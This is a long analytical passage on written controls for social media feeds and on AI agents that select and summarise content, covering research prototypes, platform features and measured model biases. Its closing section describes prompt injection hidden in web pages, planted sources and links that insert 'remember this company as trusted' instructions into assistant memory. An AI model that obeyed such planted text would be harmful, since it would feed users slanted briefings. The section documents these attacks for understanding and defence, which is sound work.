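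But the work put many of them off. Four people put a lot of effort into improving their feeds and thought it worthwhile, while five made only small edits. The other six found that their first feed fell short, and either gave up on it or built a different one. One participant wanted more control but admitted, "I also want to continue to be lazy". Some also disliked seeing their preferences in writing. One person wanted to see less about a political conflict for the sake of their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when others had to live through it. People don't have to write down such preferences when a system learns from their clicks.

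### Stanford's interviews: questions before the feed

People may leave things out of a request because they haven't thought of them. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the articulation gap, and they built a GPT-5-based interviewer to close it. It asks one question at a time, first about the feed's purpose, then about the topics it should include, and then about qualities such as tone. After each answer, the user says whether the preference is mild, ordinary or essential.

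The system turns the answers into a long specification, with examples of posts that deserve high, middling and low scores. A language model discards irrelevant posts in one pass and rates the rest in another. The researchers had tried doing both in one pass, but posts on forbidden topics then scored well for their other merits.

One participant asked for news of "my community". The interviewer asked where that was, learned it was northeast Ohio, and produced a feed that the participant preferred for its local focus. Given Trattner's sentence, the interviewer might ask whether a flood warning for the user's own street counts as a disaster video.

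To test the method, the researchers had 400 people describe a feed in their own words. About half then went through the interview, while the others wrote a second description using a short list of things to consider. Everyone then compared the feeds from their first and second attempts without being told which was which.

| Second attempt | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the original |
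|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written list | 33% | 37% | 28% |

A second try with a list made no reliable difference, so the questions themselves seem to have helped. But the gain was modest. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50% in their original feeds, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. They may have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had worked on it. The interview took longer than the list, but people found it slightly less frustrating and no more demanding.

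The test was limited to a single session and a stored set of at most 20,000 posts. Participants were told in advance that the system could not handle images, video or posts from specific people, so the test covered neither half of Trattner's sentence.

Detailed requests also caused problems. Some people found their interview feeds repetitive. A *Star Wars* fan got posts that had nothing to do with *Star Wars*, apparently because the extra criteria had diluted the main one. Participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes pasting them in word for word. Popowski and colleagues accept that such suggestions help form preferences as well as express them. They sensibly recommend presenting suggestions as provisional, but this relies on the good faith of whoever runs the interview.

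### Attie: a coding agent builds the feed

A custom feed on Bluesky is a program on a server that returns a list of posts when somebody opens it. Attie, which Bluesky announced in March 2026, uses a coding agent to build one from a user's description. The company's chief innovation officer, Jay Graber, wrote on the blog The Liquid Frontier that using it feels more like having a conversation than configuring software. Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant* quotes an example from Attie's website: "Show me electronic music and experimental sound from people in my network". According to heise online's *Bluesky introduces AI assistant "Attie" for custom social feeds*, the agent runs on Anthropic's Claude model. Attie is a separate app that started as an invitation-only test.

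Bluesky's announcement does not describe how the agent makes its choices. To carry out Trattner's request, the agent would have to find the newspaper's account, decide what counts as a disaster video, and turn "fewer" into a rule. Code has an advantage here because it can count the videos and allow, for example, two a day. A model that scores posts one at a time cannot tell the second video of the day from the twentieth. But a user who can't read code sees only the resulting feed. The Letter Two's *Bluesky Thinks AI Can Fix What Platforms Broke on Social Media* (2026) noted at the launch that Attie did not allow manual curation, so a user who disliked the result had to ask again.

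Attie has since expanded beyond feeds. In July it gained Quests, a research mode for exploring trends and communities on the network, according to Begeek's *Avec Attie, Bluesky veut aider les utilisateurs à comprendre le web social* (2026). In October Bluesky added tools for making websites, games, quizzes and polls, according to 24matins' *Attie* (2026). heise online's *Bluesky bohrt KI-Tool „Attie“ auf* (2026) remarked that the company preferred to advertise the update on X rather than to its own users.

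Graber defends Attie by arguing that the big platforms use AI to keep people on their sites and shape what they see, while an open network can give users control of the same technology. Many Bluesky users wanted no AI at all. *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI* (Tangermann, 2026) collects replies to the announcement, including one that asked how to block it.

Other critics like the aim but not the product. Trezy, in *The Marshmallow Test*, objected that Bluesky had celebrated its community of independent developers and then signalled that it was willing to compete with them. In half baked's *thoughts on attie* (2026), a developer who works on AI tools called Attie's interface "demo-ware at best" and argued that anyone could get better results by connecting an ordinary chatbot to Bluesky's data. The developer also complained that Attie does not store the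 websites it makes on the user's own data server. This is a serious objection, since the main promise of Bluesky's underlying technology is that people hold their own data and can take it elsewhere.

Mike Masnick, who discloses that he sits on Bluesky's board, defends Attie in Techdirt. He used an advanced version to build a personal news digest, and when it picks a story he doesn't want, he explains why and it adjusts. He also notes that two other services, Graze and Surf, had let people make AI-powered feeds for some time without much fuss. At the end of October, the independent developer dame.is wrote in *On Attie, atproto, and AI* that neither the worst fears nor the best hopes had come true after seven months. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well Attie's feeds match users' requests, so for now the argument rests on principle and personal experience.

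### CTRL-Rec: a request inside a conventional ranker

Running a large language model over every post is too slow and expensive for a platform the size of Instagram, as El Malki and colleagues concede about their own design. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, instead add the request to the usual scoring rule as one more term:

score = usual engagement score + (weight × predicted satisfaction with the item, given the request)

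Predicting that satisfaction quickly is difficult. The researchers first had a language model judge how well films matched many varied invented requests, producing 220,000 examples. They then trained two smaller models to imitate those judgements. One converts a request into a list of numbers, the other converts a film, and multiplying the two lists together gives an estimate of the match. A platform can prepare the numbers for its whole catalogue in advance, so each new request requires running a language model only once.

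This is fast enough to influence which items the system fetches. That matters a great deal for a local newspaper, because a method that only re-ranks a shortlist cannot add an article that was left off it.

The researchers tested the method on films because no large, up-to-date public collection of posts was available. In a simulation, a language model tried to make one person's recommendations resemble another's. Filters for genre and decade closed much of the gap between the two sets, and written requests closed roughly 30% to 45% of the remainder.

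Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, then spent eight minutes with the filters alone and eight with the filters plus written requests. On a seven-point scale, they rated the ease of expressing what they wanted at 6.2 with written requests and 3.2 without. Their sense of control rose from 4.4 to 5.4 and their satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.7. The share of recommended films they had already seen fell from 15% to 5%. They marked about the same share of films as interesting either way (16% and 14%), which suggests that a platform can accept written requests without losing engagement. But 19 film enthusiasts are a small and unusual group, and a catalogue of well-known films changes far more slowly than the news.

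Neither CTRL-Rec nor the Stanford system handles requests about the make-up of a whole feed, such as half of one thing and half of another. "Fewer disaster videos" is a request of this kind. A system that scores items separately can only lower each disaster video's score by a certain amount, which might remove all of them on a quiet day but could still let dozens through during a hurricane.

### MySky: sliders instead of sentences

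MySky, the Bluesky feed with an open settings panel, instead shows users the pipeline and lets them set its numbers. In the panel that DiResta and Kramer show, 30% of the candidate posts come from followed accounts and 25% are popular posts, while predicted engagement and constructiveness have equal weight.

These controls are precise, but they are a poor fit for Trattner's sentence. A user could raise the share of followed accounts to see more of the newspaper, but they would also see more of everyone else they follow. They could also reduce the share of popular posts, where most disaster videos presumably come from. The constructiveness score would not necessarily help. According to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), it marks down faults such as scapegoating and toxicity, and a calmly captioned earthquake video has neither.

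In return, the sliders give users certainty about what each setting does. A panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows where a post came from and how each part of the ranking affected its position. Bonsai's participants lacked this information. They could usually guess which of their instructions had let a post in, but not which source had supplied it, so they did not know what to change.

A feed can also combine written descriptions with sliders. In AT Protocol's *MySky*, dated September 2026, Jonathan Stray wrote that a language-model scorer was "coming soon", which would let users describe their ideal feed in their own words. If the panel shows that score beside the others, users can see how much weight their description has.

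### What the large platforms offer

The biggest platforms have also introduced written or topic-based controls. Trattner and *Social media’s next evolution* (2026), Ammon News' reprint of a TechCrunch article, describe the main ones.

| Control | Introduced | How it works | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads, Dear Algo | February 2026 | The user publishes a post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something | The request is public |
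| Threads, Your Algo | June 2026 | The user makes the same kind of request privately | It lasts one, three or seven days |
| Instagram, Your Algorithm | December 2025 for short videos, June 2026 for the main feed | The user sees the topics Instagram has inferred and asks for more or less | It deals in topics |
| Facebook, Your Algorithm | October 2026 | The user describes interests and gives feedback in their own words | Facebook combines the request with its other signals |
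| TikTok, Manage Topics | 2024 | The user moves sliders for broad topics, and since 2025 can also filter keywords and their synonyms | The sliders do not remove a topic entirely |

With these controls, the company decides most of what Trattner's sentence leaves open. On Threads, a request for "fewer" expires within a week, which suits someone who needs a rest from one hurricane but not someone who never wants such videos. On TikTok, turning down the current affairs slider might reduce posts from the local newspaper as well as disaster videos. Facebook comes closest to accepting the sentence as written. Meta says that language models interpret what people write there and that recommendations can change within the same session. But Facebook adds the request to the signals it already uses, and users have no obvious way to find out how much weight it gets.

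### When behaviour contradicts the instruction

Trattner asks what should happen when a person's later behaviour conflicts with their instruction. He imagines someone who spends two weeks reading everything about a serious illness while a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and the worry passes, but the feed may go on offering articles about the illness, because viewing time alone doesn't show whether someone was reading out of fear or enjoyment.

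Under the CTRL-Rec formula, a user's request can be outweighed even if nobody cancels it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the request has a weight of 0.5.

| | Engagement score | Match with the request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper's report | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Disaster video, on the day of the request | 0.34 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| Disaster video, after the user has watched several | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.65 |

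On the first day, the user's request puts the newspaper well ahead. The user then watches a few clips of a flood, and the predicted engagement for disaster videos rises from 0.34 to 0.60. The next disaster video scores 0.65 and overtakes the newspaper, although the user's instruction has not changed.

Other formulas produce rankings that are harder to overturn. Carroll and colleagues mention multiplying the two scores as an alternative to adding them. In this example, multiplying would give the newspaper 0.162 and the disaster video 0.06, even after the flood. The video could outrank the newspaper only if its engagement score were more than nine times as high. A filter that removes every item below a certain match would be stricter still, since no amount of watching could bring the video back.

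Somebody has to choose the formula and the weight. Carroll and colleagues suggest that users might set the weight themselves, but add that platforms usually choose such numbers by experimenting on their users. If a company judges those experiments by time spent, it will tend to choose a weight that rarely reduces engagement.

There is a case for using people's behaviour as well as their stated instructions. People's interests change, and few will remember to withdraw an instruction they gave months ago. Some of Bonsai's participants thought a platform could already tell what they wanted from their likes, and several asked for a mixture of both methods. Khambatta's experiment showed that people also enjoy much of the content predicted from their clicks. Someone who has banned disaster videos might still be glad to see one if the river in their own town is rising.

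Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should hold for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, and that reading one related article should not end it. He would let a milder "show less" request keep adapting to behaviour, provided the platform makes clear what "show less" means. He also wants platforms to explain how they interpreted a request and what they will show instead.

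This seems right, mainly because one mistake is easier to correct than the other. People who no longer need a ban can lift it, especially if the app reminds them of it now and then. But if a ban wears off without their knowing, they may never learn why the videos came back, and may conclude that the controls don't work. One of Bonsai's participants had concluded this about Twitter after asking to see less of some things and continuing to see them.

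Trattner proposes testing platforms on this by checking over time whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" reduces how often a topic appears. Such a test would take far fewer resources than the experiments on polarisation, and it would show how Facebook weighs a request against its other signals after a month.

### How many people use the controls

Very few people seem to use feed controls, but good figures are hard to find. Carroll and colleagues write that people rarely use traditional controls such as "see less often" buttons, and that the buttons often don't work when they do. Lazar and colleagues also judge that only a small minority use such controls. Neither group gives a percentage, and Meta's written controls are too new for there to be much evidence about them.

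As a rough indication, MySky's 60,000 daily users amount to about 0.13% of Bluesky's 47 million registered accounts. That share understates uptake because many of those accounts are inactive, but it also counts anyone who opens MySky's feed, whether or not they move its sliders. Popowski and colleagues mention that Bluesky has tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users each, which suggests that many people are happy to use a feed somebody else designed.

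Better design might lead more people to customise their feeds. Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, regard usability as a major barrier. They built controls into the Bluesky feed so that people could adjust it while browsing, and their user study suggests that this increased people's sense of agency. Bonsai's participants had also asked for controls within the feed. Writing a sentence is also easier than searching through menus, but Bonsai's volunteers still often found it too much trouble, even though they had signed up to build feeds and were paid $50.

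El Malki and colleagues worry about "user agency theatre", in which a company justifies leaving its ranking unchanged by pointing to controls that hardly anyone uses. Publishing how many people make requests and how much their feeds change as a result would show whether this is happening. Trattner says that even good controls are no substitute for safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

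## Agents that gather, select and summarise content

Written controls help only people who know what to ask for and make the effort to ask. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (OpenAI, 2025) described a similar problem with ChatGPT, which was limited by what people knew to ask for and always left the next step to them. OpenAI responded with an agent that worked out overnight what a person might want to know, researched it, and had a briefing ready in the morning.

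Such an agent does more than the feed builders on Bluesky. It creates its own profile of the user, decides what to look up, selects what seems worth knowing and writes it up.

### ChatGPT Pulse, from chats to cards

OpenAI's Pulse ran from September 2025 until the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT drew each night on the user's past chats, any feedback they had given, and its memory, which stores facts about the user between conversations. Users could also let it read their Gmail and Google Calendar, but this access was off by default. They could not use Pulse with memory turned off.

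Pulse used this user model to choose subjects to research. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, also lists news and trends as an input, including subjects close to those the user had already explored. OpenAI aimed to balance the familiar and the new, but the page gives no weights for the signals, so users could not tell what balance they were getting.

ChatGPT then did the research and summarised it on a set of illustrated cards. Each card vanished after a day unless the user saved it or asked a question about it. Users could give a card a thumbs up or down, or write in to ask for something the next morning, such as a list of free local events that would go ahead in any weather. They could also look through their past feedback and delete it.

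In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has asked how to improve an urban garden. Pulse has stored that the user loves tomatoes, so it researches the best variety for their space in case they want to plant some, although they didn't ask about tomatoes. When the guess is right, the user gets something they would not have thought to request. Stanford's interviewer tries to uncover such wants by asking questions.

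A student who tested Pulse had a similar experience while planning his time off in Taiwan. A card suggested timing his plans to the release of train tickets, which he said he would never have looked up. OpenAI chose this testimonial, but it also shows why a digest is hard to check. Someone who didn't know the information existed can't tell what else the search found that the card left out.

Pulse's guesses alone were not enough for many of the student testers, who began to find it useful only once they told it what they wanted to see. OpenAI also warned that Pulse might offer tips for a project the user had already finished. Trattner raised the same problem with his example of a reader who keeps getting articles about an illness after the scare has passed. An agent that reads private chats has more old worries to draw on than a feed that records clicks.

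### What replaced Pulse, and its rivals

Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026) reports that on 17 June 2026 OpenAI gave 14 days' notice that it would retire Pulse, which was still a preview for subscribers to the expensive Pro plan. OpenAI had hoped to offer it to everyone. The company explained that proactive help works best when it is personal, geared to action and steerable by the user, and that people had used tasks within Pulse heavily. It moved the daily briefing into scheduled tasks, an existing feature that it upgraded the same day, in which users tell ChatGPT what to do and when.

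Free accounts gained access to ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool in August, according to *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool* (Bonifacic, 2026). Free users can have three active tasks, each running at most once a day, while Pro users can have 15 and run them hourly, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. A monitoring task can compare its findings with those from previous runs, alert the user to relevant changes, and stop once it meets a condition the user has set.

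This gives the initiative back to users in principle, but they can easily hand it over again. OpenAI suggests that former Pulse users ask ChatGPT to choose whatever they might find useful or interesting, based on their chats and emails. Some tasks also start without a request. For example, connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may create a weekly update, which users have to switch off if they don't want it.

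Google's closest equivalent is Daily Brief, which it announced in May 2026 in *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help*. Daily Brief grew out of CC, an experiment that emailed people a summary of their inbox. It became free in September, according to Droid Life's *Google makes Gemini's Daily Brief a free feature* (2026). 9to5Google's *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US* (2026) describes three sections: urgent items, other items with dates, and suggested steps towards the user's long-term goals. Google says users can open a menu under any item to see where it came from.

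Google's information agents come closer to choosing a person's news than Daily Brief does, since Daily Brief deals mostly with errands. Google says in *A new era for AI Search* that these agents monitor blogs, news sites and social posts for changes relevant to a question the user has set, and send what it calls a synthesised update.

| Product | What it draws on | What the user gets | Who can use it |
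|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pulse | Memory, chats and feedback, with Gmail and Calendar if the user agrees | Research cards each morning | Pro subscribers, September 2025 to about July 2026 |
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | The user's instruction, the web, connected apps | A briefing or alert on the user's schedule | Upgraded version: paid plans from June 2026, free accounts from August |
| Gemini Daily Brief | Gmail, Calendar, other connected apps, Gemini chats | A list of priorities and next steps | US subscribers from May 2026, free in the US from September |
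| Google information agents | The web, social posts, live finance, shopping and sports data | An update when something changes | Top-tier subscribers from June 2026 |

The June date for the information agents comes from 9to5Google's *Google AI Mode starts rolling out Search agents* (2026). Samsung's similar briefing, Now Brief, draws on sources including the phone's calendar and health app, according to Android Central's *I finally found a Gemini feature I love*. Google may go further. McNeal (2026), in *Google wants to transform Search into a proactive ‘personal knowledge agent’*, describes a leaked plan for a version of Search that would adapt to each user, prompt them to share more personal information, and eventually act for them.

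OpenAI's launch post and Google's two announcements include no measurements of how accurate or complete the briefings are. The available measurements come from research prototypes.

### An agent between the user and the platform

Xu, Ning and colleagues (2025) place an agent, which they call a protective shield, between a person and a platform's recommender. Their system, *InstructAgent*, was first called iAgent, and some later work still uses that name. The platform supplies its ranked list as usual. A language model reads the person's written instruction, adds background knowledge about the subject and decides whether to look anything up. It reorders the list to suit the instruction and the person's history. It then checks that the new list contains the same items as the original, and tries again if it has dropped or added any.

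A fuller version, Instruct²Agent, also keeps a written profile of the person. To build it, the model looks at two items, one the person chose and one picked at random, and guesses which one the person chose. It then sees the answer, along with the person's review if they wrote one, and revises the profile. Other users' behaviour doesn't affect the profile.

The researchers tested both versions on records from Amazon, the book site Goodreads and the review site Yelp. Each test list held one item that the person had chosen and nine random ones. For Amazon books, Instruct²Agent ranked the chosen item first 35% of the time, compared with 31% for the best existing system and 10% for chance. For Goodreads, it did so 31% of the time, compared with 22% for the best existing system. Across all four datasets and several measures, Instruct²Agent scored 16.6% higher on average than the best existing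 system.

The researchers also planted "advertisements" in the lists. By their measure, Instruct²Agent filtered out 77% of these for Amazon books and 88% for Yelp, compared with at most 70% and 76% for existing systems. But the advertisements were random items from another category, such as a film in a list of books. A real book advertiser would target people who read similar books, which would make the advertisement much harder for the agent to spot.

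The instructions were also artificial. A language model wrote each one from the person's review of the item the agent was supposed to find. The researchers removed many of the instructions that revealed the item, but the rest were still based on reviews by people who already knew it. Real users write their requests before they have found the item, and often don't know what they want.

Two smaller results matter for any agent that builds a user model. Adding the profile made the model more likely to garble the list, apparently because it lost track of some items in the longer text, although the final check cut such errors at least twentyfold. The agent also did worse for the most active users than for the others (33% against 38% on Amazon books), which Xu and colleagues attribute to language models' trouble with long texts. If they are right, giving an agent more of a user's history can make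 its choices worse.

InstructAgent can only reorder what the platform has already picked. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) finds more items through the related-item lists that most shops and video sites show beside each product or film. The agent starts from one such list, chooses the item most likely to lead to useful suggestions, opens its page in the background and adds the related items it finds there. It repeats this for eight rounds, then selects ten items from everything it has collected. If the user wants variety and the list is mostly action films, for example, the agent might open a horror film's page, because that page will probably suggest more horror.

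This suits requests about the make-up of a whole list, which CTRL-Rec and the Stanford system could not handle. Sato tested four such requests on simulated platforms, with 100 users per dataset.

| Request for ten recommendations | Platform's own list | AgentRecommender |
|---|---|---|
| Five films from before 1990 and five later ones | Met in 0% of cases | Met in 68% |
| As many film genres as possible | 5.5 genres | 8.9 genres |
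| As many music genres as possible | 2.5 genres | 4.3 genres |
| Five cheap household products and five dearer ones | Met in 16% of cases | Met in 64% |

InstructAgent scored the same as the platform in every row because reordering ten items does not change which items are in the list. Even a single round of exploring gave AgentRecommender a clear lead. The agent saw only the items' names and had to judge their age, genre or price from general knowledge, which worked better for the age of a film than for the price of a saucepan.

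These scores measure the mix of items, not whether anybody would want them. Sato expects the items to be relevant because each is only a few links from the starting point, but a list can meet the request perfectly and still be full of dull films. The agent also can't find films that the platform never recommends, because it can only follow the platform's links.

### Bringing one's own data

A user model can combine data from several services. Amazon records what someone bought but not what they watched on YouTube that evening, and neither company knows whether a laptop was for work or a present. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* that only the user can bring this information together. Companies rarely share such data with competitors, but many let people download their own records, and a language model can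 read the resulting mix of files.

Fifteen people tested this by downloading their histories from Amazon, Google and X and running the agents themselves, sharing only the scores with the researchers. In one test, the agent had to pick out a person's next three months of Amazon purchases from a list that also contained 40 decoys. With Amazon data alone, it placed at least one real purchase in its top five 86.6% of the time. Adding the person's Google searches and YouTube history raised this to 90%.

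In the other test, the agent found YouTube videos and participants judged them without knowing which data it had used to choose each one. They wanted to watch 53% of the videos chosen from their YouTube history alone and 62% of those chosen with the extra data. Most of the gain came from videos meant to explore new interests, where the figure rose from 45% to 58%. For videos similar to what they already watched, it rose only from 62% to 65%.

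The second result is more interesting because it suggests that an agent with data about more of someone's life can broaden their feed as well as confirm their habits. But both comparisons tested an agent with more data against the same agent with less, and neither included YouTube's own recommender, which learns from an enormous number of other viewers. The 351 purchase tests also came from the same 15 people, so they are weaker evidence than 351 independent tests would be.

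Wang and colleagues take seriously the objection that this arrangement could be worse for privacy than the one it replaces. If the agent runs on a large AI company's servers, a single company may see a fuller picture of someone's life than any platform has had. They expect this problem to be temporary because they think models will soon run on people's own devices, with protected servers for heavier work. That forecast may prove right, but their own participants used Anthropic's Claude models, after identifying details were removed.

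### Profiles that people can read and change

A user model written in plain language can at least be readable. In *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, a position paper without experiments, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose what they call a user-controlled intent layer. It would hold lasting tastes as well as temporary wishes, exclusions and limits on what an agent may do. A user might rule out emotionally intense content for one week, or ask for a quiet hotel instead of a photogenic one.

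User preferences are hard to record in a form that suits both people and software. Plain sentences are easy to read but hard to apply consistently, while the strings of numbers inside a recommender are easy to apply consistently but hard to read. Simple tags cannot express exceptions or time limits. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest three layers, with sentences at the top, numbers at the bottom and a structured record in the middle. The record would show how long each entry lasts, where it applies, how certain it is and where it came from. People could then see which entries they had stated and which the system had inferred.

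Such a record would help with some of the failures described so far. An interest in an illness could be set to expire, and a user could delete a mistaken entry about loving tomatoes once instead of voting down a series of cards. Pulse offered part of this by letting users delete their feedback and turn memory off.

Liu and colleagues also warn that if a profile is clear enough for its owner to correct, somebody else can exploit it, and that an agent that sees several parts of a person's life may infer things they never disclosed. They want people to be able to take their profile from one service to another, but point out that this is of little use if people cannot withdraw it afterwards or control what the new service does with it. They leave open whether an agent should serve a person's passing desires or their long-term goals when the two conflict.

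### What models choose by default

No profile covers everything, so an agent must often decide for itself what counts as interesting or relevant. Outsiders and the company that runs the agent may try to steer these decisions, but language models also have unintended biases.

Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) measured some of them in *Polarization by Default*. They took 5,000 posts each from X, Bluesky and Reddit, and repeatedly asked a model to pick the top ten from a random hundred. They tested three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) with six prompts. Four prompts each asked for one kind of post: popular, engaging, informative or controversial. A fifth asked for posts that would interest a general audience, and the "neutral" prompt was "Rank these posts."

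Pagan and colleagues ran 100 trials for each of 54 combinations of model, platform and prompt. They report 540,000 selections, but this is the number of posts shown to the models. The models produced 5,400 lists containing 54,000 choices, which is still a large sample.

The researchers gave the models only the text of each post, cut off after 200 characters, without the author's name, the like count or any information about the reader. They then used other software to score the posts for qualities such as polarisation and toxicity, and compared the chosen posts with the pool.

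Polarisation showed the strongest effect. The models favoured posts with higher polarisation scores by a statistically significant margin in 53 of the 54 combinations, and the average difference was roughly half a standard deviation. The preference was similar across the three models, and the wording of the prompt changed its size without removing it. Two other tendencies did depend on the prompt, as these averages across the three models show.

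| Chosen posts compared with the pool | "Engaging" prompt | "Informative" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation (scale of 0 to 1) | +0.157 | +0.149 |
| Toxicity (scale of 0 to 1) | +0.095 | −0.086 |
| Positive sentiment (scale of −1 to 1) | −0.105 | +0.027 |

When prompted to select for engagement, the models, mainly Claude and Gemini, picked more toxic and gloomier posts. GPT-4o Mini's selections changed much less between prompts. When prompted to select for information, all three models avoided toxic posts. A sentence of instruction was therefore enough to reverse the preference for toxicity, but the preference for polarising posts remained.

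The neutral prompt raised polarisation by 0.208, more than any other prompt except the one that asked for controversy (0.231). Every prompt ended by telling the model to rank the posts from most to least relevant, but the neutral prompt specified no reader or purpose, so the ranking depended on the model's own criteria for relevance.

The models consistently selected a larger share of posts about news and social issues than the pool contained, and a smaller share about daily life. This raises a doubt about the main finding, because the researchers used the same model to score polarisation and sort posts by topic. On each platform, the average polarisation score almost matches the share of posts about news and social issues: 0.45 and 45% on X, 0.80 and 78% on Bluesky, and 0.82 and 82% on Reddit. Some of the apparent preference for polarising posts may therefore be a preference for posts about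 public affairs. A digest that replaces posts about friends' holidays with politics would still change what a person reads, even if the agent does not seek out hostility.

For X, the team also estimated authors' politics from their profiles and sample posts. Left-leaning authors wrote 17.9% of the posts in the pool but about 27% of those chosen, while right-leaning authors' share fell from 43.4% to about 39%. On these figures, right-leaning authors still lead, so Pagan and colleagues overstate the change when they write that it inverts the platform's political make-up. The shift towards left-leaning authors appeared in all three models and under most prompts. It was largest with the prompt for controversial posts and almost disappeared with the prompt for posts likely to be popular.

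The models had no information about who wrote each post, so they were favouring subjects and ways of writing that left-leaning authors in this sample used more often. Hiding authors' identities would therefore not reduce this bias. The estimates are limited because more than a third of the authors could not be classified, and the sample may not represent X as a whole. The results for gender and minority status were too weak to support firm conclusions.

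It is uncertain how far these findings apply to today's briefings. Two of the three models were small and dated when the team tested them around the turn of 2026, and by May 2026 Google had made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default in its AI search. The test also left out personalisation, which could outweigh a model's own leanings or add to them. It did not include an engagement-ranked feed for comparison, so it cannot show whether a person who switches from such a feed to an agent would see more or less polarising material.

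### Errors and slant in the summary

An agent can also misreport the material it selects. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

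These answers to direct questions came from mid-2025 models, and newer models may well do better. But any remaining errors add up across a briefing. If each item has a 5% chance of containing a serious mistake, and the mistakes are independent, a ten-item digest has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. An agent that stores what it has read may also carry a mistake into the next day's search.

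Slant is harder to measure than factual error, because a summary can mislead by omission even if every sentence is accurate. Showing that slant changes readers' views is harder still. The closest evidence that it does comes from Burton's miniature platform, where the choice of posts affected people's beliefs, but participants read the posts themselves rather than a model's summary of them.

However, Pagan and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* analysis that found chatbots to have a depolarising effect compared with social media. They see no contradiction with their own results, because a model can express moderate opinions in conversation and still pick divisive posts when asked to choose. A briefing agent both selects and summarises, so it might choose the day's most divisive subjects and then describe them in calm, reasonable prose. It isn't clear whether this would leave readers more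 polarised or less. Researchers could test this by giving some people the digest and others the original articles, then asking both groups what they believe and how they feel about the other side.

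## Content written to steer the agent

The leanings that Pagan and colleagues measured got into the models by accident. Businesses, campaigns and publishers may also try to steer agents on purpose, because they gain readers when agents pick their pages. They only need to publish text that the agents will read.

A conventional recommender keeps its instructions separate from its data, so no wording in a post can change how the software counts likes. A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the pages it has fetched as one long text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) explains that many applications have no reliable way of preserving the boundary between these parts, so a model may follow an instruction that a stranger wrote into a page. A model that ignored every such instruction could still be misled, because an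 agent has to rely on some of what it reads to be useful.

### Tuned writing, planted sources and prompt injection

The mildest way to influence an agent is to write in a style that language models favour. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, and *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026) lists a growing number of tools that automate it. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research which found that adding citations could raise a low-placed page's presence in AI answers by up to 115%. Statistics, accurate technical terms and an early summary also help. Much of this is good writing and need not deceive anyone, but citations and statistics become a weaker sign of quality once people add them for show.

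Planted sources are pages that misrepresent who is behind them or how widely others share their view. Someone might invent an institute, or set up several seemingly unrelated sites that all recommend the same product. These pages mislead the agent with false evidence rather than instructions. *Position* (2026) cites an OECD incident record about planted material that skewed AI recommendations and misled consumers in China.

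Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though it came from the content, not the user or operator. The text is often invisible to people. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, traces the hiding of text to the old trick of gaming search engines with white text on a white background.

People who game a conventional recommender usually use bought likes and fake accounts to mislead it about what other people enjoy. Users still see the promoted post and can judge it for themselves. An agent that judges posts only by their text, as in Pagan's test, would ignore bought likes, but these could still work on Bonsai, which counts engagement in its final ranking step.

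| Method | What it fakes | Whom it deceives | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought likes and fake accounts | Other people's interest | The ranking system, and users who trust the numbers | The promoted post |
| Tuned writing | Possibly nothing | Possibly nobody | The agent's answer, and the page if they open it |
| Planted sources | Expertise or independent agreement | The model, then the user | The agent's answer, perhaps with links to the planted pages |
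| Prompt injection | An instruction from the user or operator | The model, then the user | The agent's answer, but rarely the injected text |

Khodayari and colleagues looked for known forms of injection at 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed them on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Including cases from two other sources, they collected 15,387 injections. About 87% were invisible to an ordinary visitor, mostly because they were in parts of a page that browsers don't display. Most were meant to disrupt AI systems, keep them from reusing content or expose them as bots. Only about a tenth were meant to promote a product, source or person.

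Users may miss even visible text, because they use a digest to avoid reading the pages themselves. A site can also show agents a different page from the one it shows people, and this search would have missed such cases.

### Planting a preference in the agent's memory

Some companies target the agent's user model, where the effect can last much longer than one answer. Microsoft (2026) found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links that had passed through email over 60 days. The links typically looked like buttons for summarising a page with AI, but they also contained instructions for the assistant to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. The companies were legitimate businesses in fields including health and finance.

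In one of Microsoft's imagined examples, an assistant has stored one news outlet as the most reliable source. When the user asks for the day's top stories, the assistant takes its headlines and framing from that outlet, and the user believes the overview is balanced. By then the user may have forgotten clicking the button. Microsoft compares the technique to adware, software that stays on a computer and keeps showing advertisements.

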